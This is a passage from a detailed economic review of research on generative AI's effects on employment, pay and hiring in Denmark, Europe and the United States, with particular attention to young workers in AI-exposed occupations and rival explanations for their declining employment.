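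The stable share is the most convincing of these replies, although a total for all ages can hide a fall among the young. The survey covered only people who already worked in the 11 occupations, so it missed graduates who had not been hired. Employers that have not adopted AI may also stop hiring because they expect it to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero, and their model does not account for it. The groups of workplaces are also not cleanly separated, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer had taken no initiative.

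### Later evidence from Denmark and elsewhere in Europe

Economists at Denmark's central bank have since found signs of an effect on hiring. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 data, then compared later departures from that trend with those of similar firms that reported no AI use. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

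The whole employment gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, where employment fell about 15% below trend. These firms hired fewer people, but departures did not rise. Across all adopters, employment was about 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not respond to adoption, as Humlum and Vestergaard also found.

The longer period can explain only part of the disagreement on employment. The gap widened at a roughly steady rate from 2023, so it would have been several per cent by December 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. Firm size probably matters more. About 90% of their respondents worked in the public sector or in private firms with at least 25 employees, so small firms had little weight in their results. The definition of adoption also differs, because a firm that reported using AI in 2023 had started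 early, while a workplace that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 may only just have begun.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm may adopt AI and decide to hire less as part of the same plan. Their trends are also based on only two years, during the recovery from the pandemic. If adopters had been growing by 6% a year and slowed to 2% for reasons unrelated to AI, while non-adopters stayed on their trend, adopters would be 11% below their trend after three years (1.02³/1.06³ ≈ 0.89). The much larger shortfall in exposed occupations is some evidence against such a general slowdown, but it would also appear if firms had over-hired programmers and other office staff in those two years.

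The decline at these firms is too small to show up in employment for the whole economy. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, suggests that people who might otherwise have joined adopting firms found jobs elsewhere. Further comparisons will be harder because fewer firms remain non-users. In the survey that Bonin and colleagues used, the share of firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts it at 59%.

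Evidence from other European countries is closer to Humlum and Vestergaard's result for total employment. They cite Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2025), who used records for the whole Finnish population and found no difference in hours or earnings between exposed and other occupations. In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

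Using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% and find no reduction in employment. Their data come from surveys and company accounts, which may be too coarse for the question. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their own analysis with annual accounts instead of monthly wage records, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 5%.

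## Young workers in American payroll records

American payroll records cover millions of people and are only a month or two old when economists analyse them. They are therefore well suited to following workers in their early twenties, a group too small for most surveys to track by occupation. Unlike the Danish survey, they do not show who uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026 with data through June. In the revision, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of the same age group in other occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

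### How the study sorts workers

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP cannot distort the trend. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018, which lets them check for trends that began before ChatGPT.

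ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to official occupations. About 30% of workers have no job title on record, so the researchers fill in the title from the same person's earlier or later records where they can. They then rank occupations by the 2023 exposure score, divide them into fifths, and split the workers in each fifth into six age groups.

The least exposed fifth of occupations includes warehouse labourers, cleaners, forklift drivers and plumbers, and the most exposed fifth includes software developers and customer service representatives. Comparing the two is therefore close to comparing manual and office work. Mixed jobs such as nursing fall in the middle. The fifths contain equal numbers of occupations, but not of workers. In a similar ADP sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for a monthly dashboard, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of all employment in November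 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%.

### The 19% gap

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 jobs that young workers held in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, 89 remained in June 2026. If those jobs had grown as fast as young people's jobs in the other three fifths, there would have been 110. Employment was therefore 19% below that level (89/110 ≈ 0.81), a difference called the kept-pace gap. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

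For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026, these numbers were about 51 (57 × 0.89) and 47 (43 × 1.10), for a total of 98. The total fell only slightly, so most of the gap reflects a shift in the kinds of jobs young people hold. However, every older age group grew at the same firms.

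Overall employment could also be stable despite the gap, because people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample. Even if AI had caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would equal about 0.9% of the employment recorded in November 2022 (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21).

Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13%, from data through July 2025, and 16%, from data through September 2025. These are not directly comparable with the latest figure of 19%, because they came from a regression that compares more and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month. If a software company halves its hiring for every kind of job, the kept-pace gap includes that cut but the regression does not. Calculated the new way, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

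The within-firm estimates have not strengthened in the same way. Under the first release's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% in the original data to about 5% in the current data, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. For the second most exposed fifth, it grew from about 10% to about 12%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the instability to changes in how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. They now prefer the kept-pace gap because it needs no modelling choices, but it controls for fewer of the other things that could have affected these firms.

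### Fewer hires and little change in pay

An employer can reduce the number of young workers without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees in an occupation, and each year 40 of them leave or turn 26 and the firm hires 40 others. If it hires only 35 one year, it will have 95 at the end of that year. Something like this happened in the ADP sample. Separations, which include both resignations and dismissals, became less common among young workers after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The two groups differed in hiring. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly reports that fewer young people moved straight from outside the workforce into exposed jobs, and that layoffs contributed little to the fall in employment.

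One explanation for this pattern does not involve AI. Everyone leaves the 22–25 group within four years, so its size depends on constant hiring, while a group of 45-year-olds can stay the same size for years with very little hiring. An equal cut in hiring at all ages would therefore shrink the youngest group most. In a Fortune interview (2026), Brynjolfsson said of the gap, "Whatever it is, it's not going away". The same article cites Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. Exposed jobs may suffer more in such a market because they more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where this difference in age at entry is smaller.

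Pay has changed much less than employment, as in Denmark. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so any cuts employers made to these would not appear in the data.

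The dashboard shows uneven changes in employment across occupations. Employment of young software developers and customer service representatives has fallen substantially, while employment of their older colleagues has grown. Employment trends among stock clerks differ little by age. Employment of young home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, has grown faster than that of older aides.

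Women are more likely than men to work in the most exposed fifth of occupations (43.8% versus 32.4%). Employment there has fallen by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men since November 2022. But young women also did worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. The gap between the two fifths is 5.8 points a year for women and 5.2 for men, which suggests that women's greater losses come mostly from the occupations they work in.

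### Why AI might replace beginners first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. People can learn codified knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language or the rules of accounting, from textbooks, courses and written procedures. Tacit knowledge, such as how to calm an angry client or which of two correct designs will cause trouble later, comes from practice. New graduates have much codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, and language models learned mostly from text.

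The researchers had a language model score about 7,500 job titles for their reliance on codified and tacit knowledge. Among the youngest workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among older workers, it grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for older workers holds when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for young workers does not. The researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of codified knowledge from other changes in graduate jobs.

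A second piece of evidence comes from how people use Anthropic's Claude. Some hand over a whole task, which the researchers count as automation, while others collaborate with the model. Where the automation score was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds, and nearly the same among workers over 50. Collaborative use had no clear relation to young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the evidence relies on data from Claude's users, who are unrepresentative, and tasks that are easy to hand to a program may also be easy to send abroad.

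The explanation seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helped beginners most, as it did among customer-support staff. A model in Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) could reconcile the two. In the model, AI takes over some of juniors' simpler tasks and makes them faster at the rest. If the firm needs all the tasks in fairly fixed proportions, both changes reduce the number of juniors it needs. Juniors could offset this by taking over work from seniors, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of that in job advertisements.

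### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive because the occupations they compare differ in many ways besides AI, and because they cannot see which firms use it. ADP removes the firms' identities, so the researchers cannot add that information. They instead check how much of the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remains after adjusting for other occupational characteristics.

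| Adjustment | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed |
| --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Feasibility of remote work | −17.3 points |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and graduates together | −8.0 points |

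American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Some critics, including the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet in *Looking for the Ladder*, suggest that this could explain the gap. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

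The reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, but not all of it. In 2020 their employment held up much better in these occupations than in others, and firms may later have corrected an excess. In the panel that starts in 2018, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaked in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which a correction alone would not do. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the sample makes little difference to the result.

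Education is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. School and university closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can hardly distinguish these two possibilities, because graduates are a minority in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. In occupations where few workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so worse schooling for graduates cannot fully explain the pattern. In occupations where most workers have degrees, however, employment fell with little difference by exposure.

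Employers may avoid hiring beginners for teams that seldom meet in person, because beginners learn from the people around them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) report in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase occurred in jobs that people can do remotely, and they estimate that remote work explains 64% of it up to 2024. A large company they studied hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed, then resumed hiring them after reopening, except for teams spread over several places.

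Adjusting for remote work changes the estimate in the ADP data only a little, and the gap also appears in exposed jobs that people usually do on site, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. Lambert and Schindler had found in online career profiles that the link with AI disappeared once they took remote work into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with the ADP records, the link became stronger. The contradiction remains unresolved because the two teams studied different sets of workers and measured seniority differently, one by job title and the other by age.

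Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures also show no obvious acceleration after ChatGPT's release. The 13-point fall from mid-2020 to November 2022 works out at about five points a year, and so does the fall since. They reply that the earlier fall returned exposed occupations to normal, so its continuation needs a new cause. That is reasonable, but the new cause need not have started in November 2022. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and other factors probably account for the earlier part.

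Job advertisements raise a similar doubt. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Even a stable gap in vacancies could widen the employment gap for some years, since each reduced intake of recruits adds to the effect of the last. But advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell together, which fits a general cut in hiring better than one aimed at beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that advertisements are an imperfect guide, because AI makes them easier to write and employers may post more jobs they do not intend to fill.

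The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations. To see how much this matters, the researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths among 22- to 25-year-olds.

| Sector | ADP sample | Official survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
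| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Manufacturing and other goods | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |

The ADP records and the Census Bureau survey agree in the sectors where most people would expect AI to matter first. Across the whole economy, the gap in the survey is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, mainly because young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs grew in schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference between the two sources, but even the unweighted answers give a gap of only about 4 points. Some young office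 workers may also have moved to employers that the ADP sample covers poorly. ADP's 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole country, though it may be a fair one to banks, consultancies and software companies.

### Tests with government records and adopting firms

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link workers to employers. The records don't include occupations, so Tucker compares industries within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of state-industry groups most exposed to AI and stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates and found that some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic. However, hiring of young workers also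 dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released.

The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it can recover without the lost jobs coming back, because it measures hires as a share of current workers. A firm that has 100 young workers and hires 50 a year has a hiring rate of 50%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 44 a year, the rate is again 50%.

An immediate drop in hiring is hard to explain by AI already doing the work, because few firms can have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. It is cheaper not to recruit someone than to dismiss them two years on. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test this idea directly, but it would explain why hiring fell before most of the measured gains from AI appeared. If those employers overestimated what AI could do,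 the decline in junior jobs might prove temporary.

Their own study, revised in May 2026, uses LinkedIn career profiles to cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms and about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The decline again came mainly from slower hiring.

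Some firms in this group adopted AI as late as 2025, so part of the early fall happened before they had started. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement. Junior employment did not differ significantly in the two years before that date and was about 8% lower two years after it. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of occupations, but it has the same limits as the Danish central bank's study. Firms may have planned AI adoption and reduced hiring together, and other firms may have hired the juniors they did not. The result also conflicts with Humlum and Vestergaard's null result for young Danish workers.

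### Unemployment among graduates

Recent graduates have had more trouble finding work. In March 2026, 5.6% of those aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, compared with 3.6% in March 2019 (New York Fed, 2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market and more employers were using AI than ever. They used the Current Population Survey to compare June through August with the same months of earlier years, because young graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

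Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, either from previous summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Official statistics do not count graduates as unemployed if they want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them raised the rate by nearly two points but still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work was common.

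This result weakens the case that AI has caused a large rise in unemployment, but it does not contradict the payroll records. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a job in a shop is employed, so does not appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures. In the ADP calculation, the same person widens the gap twice, because the exposed occupation has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more. The household survey is also small, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the numbers for individual age groups and occupations were too noisy to settle the question.

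## Office and manual jobs in American national statistics

American unemployment has stayed low, though one would expect it to rise if AI were already replacing office workers across the whole economy. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, with 6.9 million people unemployed, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). But hiring has been weak. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, and that job growth averaged 71,000 a month over the year.

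Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. An unemployment rate of 4.0% and 6.9 million unemployed people imply a labour force of about 172.5 million. If everyone who left in November had been unemployed, their departure alone would have lowered the rate from 4.1% to 4.0%.

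It is therefore hard to tell whether employers want fewer workers or have fewer to choose from. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is at or near full employment and cannot create many jobs because few people are available to fill them. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research notes that net immigration is close to zero, so even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is probably enough to keep unemployment from rising. But a shortage of workers would normally push up pay, and hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices.

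The November figures do not divide neatly into office and manual work either:

| Industry | Change in jobs, November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Health care | +17,000 |
| Manufacturing | +13,000 |
| Construction | +8,000 |
| Financial activities | −5,000 |
| Retail | −6,000 |
| Government | −12,000 |
| Transport and warehousing | −13,000 |
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 |

These changes are small, and the estimate's margin of error for the whole economy is more than 100,000 jobs. The payroll survey also sorts people by their employer's industry, so a car maker's accountants count under manufacturing and a bank's security guards under finance. Looking for an effect of AI requires data over a longer period and, ideally, by occupation.

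### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses a dissimilarity index to measure how far the mix of occupations has moved from a starting date:

index = ½ × the sum of |share of workers now − share at the start| over all occupations

Here is an invented economy with four occupations:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Absolute difference |
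| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| Programmers | 10% | 11% | 1 |
| Nurses | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| Electricians | 40% | 41% | 1 |

The differences add up to 8 percentage points. The index is half of that, 4%, because each move shows up twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another. This means 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab started the index at ChatGPT's release and compared its changes with those from the periods when computers and then the internet were spreading through workplaces. Their first results, from October 2025, covered 33 months. The mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix had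 shifted more in information, finance, and professional and business services than in the economy as a whole, but the faster change in those sectors had also begun before ChatGPT.

AI-exposed workers had also not become a smaller share of the employed or a larger share of the unemployed. Unemployed people had come from occupations with about 25–35% of their tasks exposed to AI, and the figure was no higher among those who had been out of work longer.

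The Budget Lab reached much the same conclusion a year later, in its analysis of 14 October 2026. Its measures of AI use were not connected with employment or unemployment, and changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence against a large, economy-wide loss of office jobs, but the index could easily miss a smaller effect. For example, in the ADP payroll records, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 who were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell from about 57% to 52% between November 2022 and June 2026. This age group was 7.4% of the sample, so a five-percentage-point shift within it would move the index for all workers by only about 0.4 points (0.074 × 5), assuming nothing else changed. Ordinary shifts between occupations could hide a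 change that small. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale researchers acknowledge this limitation, comparing their method to one that could miss a small fire on the stove but not a burning house.

Computers and the internet took decades to change the workplace, so a similar pace in the first few years of generative AI is only limited reassurance and a poor guide to how large the change will eventually be.

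The index does not cover pay either. Edlich and Slok (2026), at Apollo, looked for an effect on pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to measure exposure. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the estimate seems to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

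The breakdown by income makes AI a doubtful explanation. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect among top earners. Low-paid workers may have less power to resist a pay cut, but their wages had also risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and a slowdown from that peak could produce the same pattern. The result also relies on Claude's users, who are unrepresentative, and pay growth in the ADP records differs little by exposure.

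### The missing white-collar jobs

Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, see more reason for concern in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) give its main figures in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. There are now about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 path.

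The fall of 700,000 is a change in a count, but the 1.5 million depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. The table shows how the 1.5 million changes under different assumptions. The rows with slower or faster growth assume a constant percentage growth rate over the seven years since the end of 2019.

| Assumption about white-collar jobs | Jobs expected now | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
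| Growth 0.5 points a year slower than the 2005–19 path | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| No change since April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Growth 0.25 points a year slower than the path | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Same growth as the rest of the economy since April 2023 | 33.7 million | 1.8 million |
| Growth 0.25 points a year faster than the path | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |

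There is no shortfall if white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than it did before the pandemic. Such a slowdown is plausible because the American labour force is now shrinking. But most of the other assumptions imply a shortfall of several hundred thousand jobs. White-collar employment also fell by about 2% while the rest of the economy grew by roughly 3.4%, so something has held back white-collar hiring in particular.

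The researchers warn that AI may not fully explain the gap, and name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. As with the payroll records, the hiring reversal explains the fall in employment better than it explains the 4.5% shortfall from the old path, since shedding excess workers should only return employment to that path. Higher interest rates and moving office work abroad could have contributed to the shortfall.

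The subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is less cautious than the caveats. The evidence for this narrowing comes from job advertisements. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. This decline is modest. If the average share had been 40%, for example, it would now be about 37–39%. As noted earlier, the New York Fed found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations had fallen together.

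The figures also do not cleanly separate office jobs from manual ones, so they cannot be read as a count of office jobs lost and manual jobs gained. The 31.9 million white-collar jobs equal only about 19% of employed Americans, and far more people than that work mainly with information. "The rest of the economy" must therefore include many office workers, along with people such as nurses whose jobs mix the two kinds of work. Health care has supplied much of American job growth in recent years, and an ageing population explains that at least as well as AI does.

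The researchers describe the missing workers as people employers never hired, rather than people they dismissed. This agrees with the payroll records and would explain why unemployment has barely reacted. Some of these people probably found other work. For example, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points for graduates in the most exposed subjects, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

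### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers say they are dismissing people because of AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such dismissals from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the dismissals they attribute to AI are at most about a third of one per cent of the total.

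The count has not risen lately. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts it at about 1,200 for October, a quarter of the long-run average. Employers now more often cite market and economic conditions, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's figures. Goldman nevertheless sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

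An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real one. A chief executive who has overhired, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. A company may also cut staff to help pay for data centres, in which case AI is a reason for the layoffs even though it does not do the work of the people who left. Companies may later scale back the layoffs they announce.

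There are also good reasons to think the count is too low. It includes only layoffs that companies announce and attribute to AI. Small firms seldom announce layoffs, and large ones may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. If a bank cancels its contract with an outside call centre because a chatbot now answers customers, the call centre may truthfully attribute its layoffs to the loss of a client.

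The biggest omission from a count of layoffs is probably the jobs that employers leave unfilled. Payroll records and the Burning Glass research both point to reduced hiring, so the count would miss most of the effect even if every employer were honest.

Researchers can study job losses without relying on employers' explanations by looking at who claims unemployment benefits. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) does this with claims data from California's Employment Development Department. Such data can include dismissals that nobody announced, but they don't show vacancies left unfilled, and new graduates who have never held a job generally cannot claim.

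Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds companies have historically held off on layoffs due to automation until downturns. If companies still do this, a low number of layoffs while the economy is growing is weak evidence that AI cannot yet do the work.

### Construction, factories and transport

AI's most visible effect on manual work so far has been to create construction jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, up from 212,000 in its early June report. If the entire increase reflects new jobs rather than revised estimates, data centres have added about 18,000 construction jobs a month, equal to a quarter of average monthly job growth across the economy this year.

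The 208,000 layoffs are a total over three and a half years, while these 319,000 jobs are the number of extra jobs at one point in time, so subtracting one from the other does not show how many jobs AI has created on balance. A dismissed designer who finds other work after three months stays in the layoff count, and an electrician who moves from one data centre to the next still occupies only one extra job. The construction estimate also depends on a trend, as the white-collar shortfall does, and it leaves out building work that high interest rates or a shortage of electricians may have prevented elsewhere.

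Most of these construction jobs will last only as long as the building boom, because a finished data centre needs far fewer people to run it than to build it. Construction employment could therefore fall sharply if companies cut their investment. The extra jobs come from heavy spending by technology companies and are not evidence of whether AI or robots can do a builder's work. CFi.CN puts worldwide capital spending by AI-related companies at over $1 trillion in 2026.

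Some of the same spending reaches factories. Rainey attributes manufacturing's gain of 13,000 jobs in November partly to investment in AI. But that was only one month's gain, and manufacturing employment declined slowly between early 2023 and the end of 2025. White-collar employment was also falling during that period, so office work did not look unusually weak compared with manufacturing alone.

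Transport and warehousing lost as many jobs in November as manufacturing gained. The industry includes dispatchers and booking clerks as well as lorry drivers and warehouse staff, and its employment depends heavily on how much people buy and ship. Trucking, for example, lost jobs after the freight boom of 2021 and 2022 ended, when driverless lorries were still too rare to have contributed. A fall in manual employment is therefore no better evidence of automation than a fall in office employment, and researchers need to know where machines are in use to estimate their effect.

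### What firms report and what productivity figures add

National employment figures do not show which firms use AI, so surveys of firms are a useful complement. Goldman's tracker, which has drawn its adoption figures from the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, now puts AI use at 25% of American firms, and above 60% in computing and publishing. The share of firms that plan to use AI within six months is 28.2%. This almost certainly includes firms that already use it, because the Census Bureau puts both questions to all firms, so the expected increase is about three percentage points.

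Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) reports that around 70% of firms used AI, based on a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Firm size can account for a gap this large. Suppose 90 firms have 10 workers each and 20% of those firms use AI, while 10 firms have 500 workers each and 70% of those firms use AI. Then 25 of the 100 firms use AI, and they employ 62% of the workers. A survey that counts every firm equally would give 25%, and one that gives large firms more weight would come closer to 62%.

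More than 80% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no impact on their employment or productivity over the previous three years, which agrees with the national employment figures. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey relies on their reports rather than measured effects, and they may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%. It also came too early to capture most of the spread of AI agents in 2026.

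The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, which in the United States would be a little over a million jobs. Employees in a separate survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Executives know more about their firms' hiring plans, but neither group has much experience with the effects they were predicting.

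The executives' forecasts also illustrate a problem with using productivity as evidence. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. Since productivity is output divided by labour, those changes imply a productivity gain of about 1.5%, close to the 1.4% that executives gave. Nearly half of the predicted gain would come from having fewer workers.

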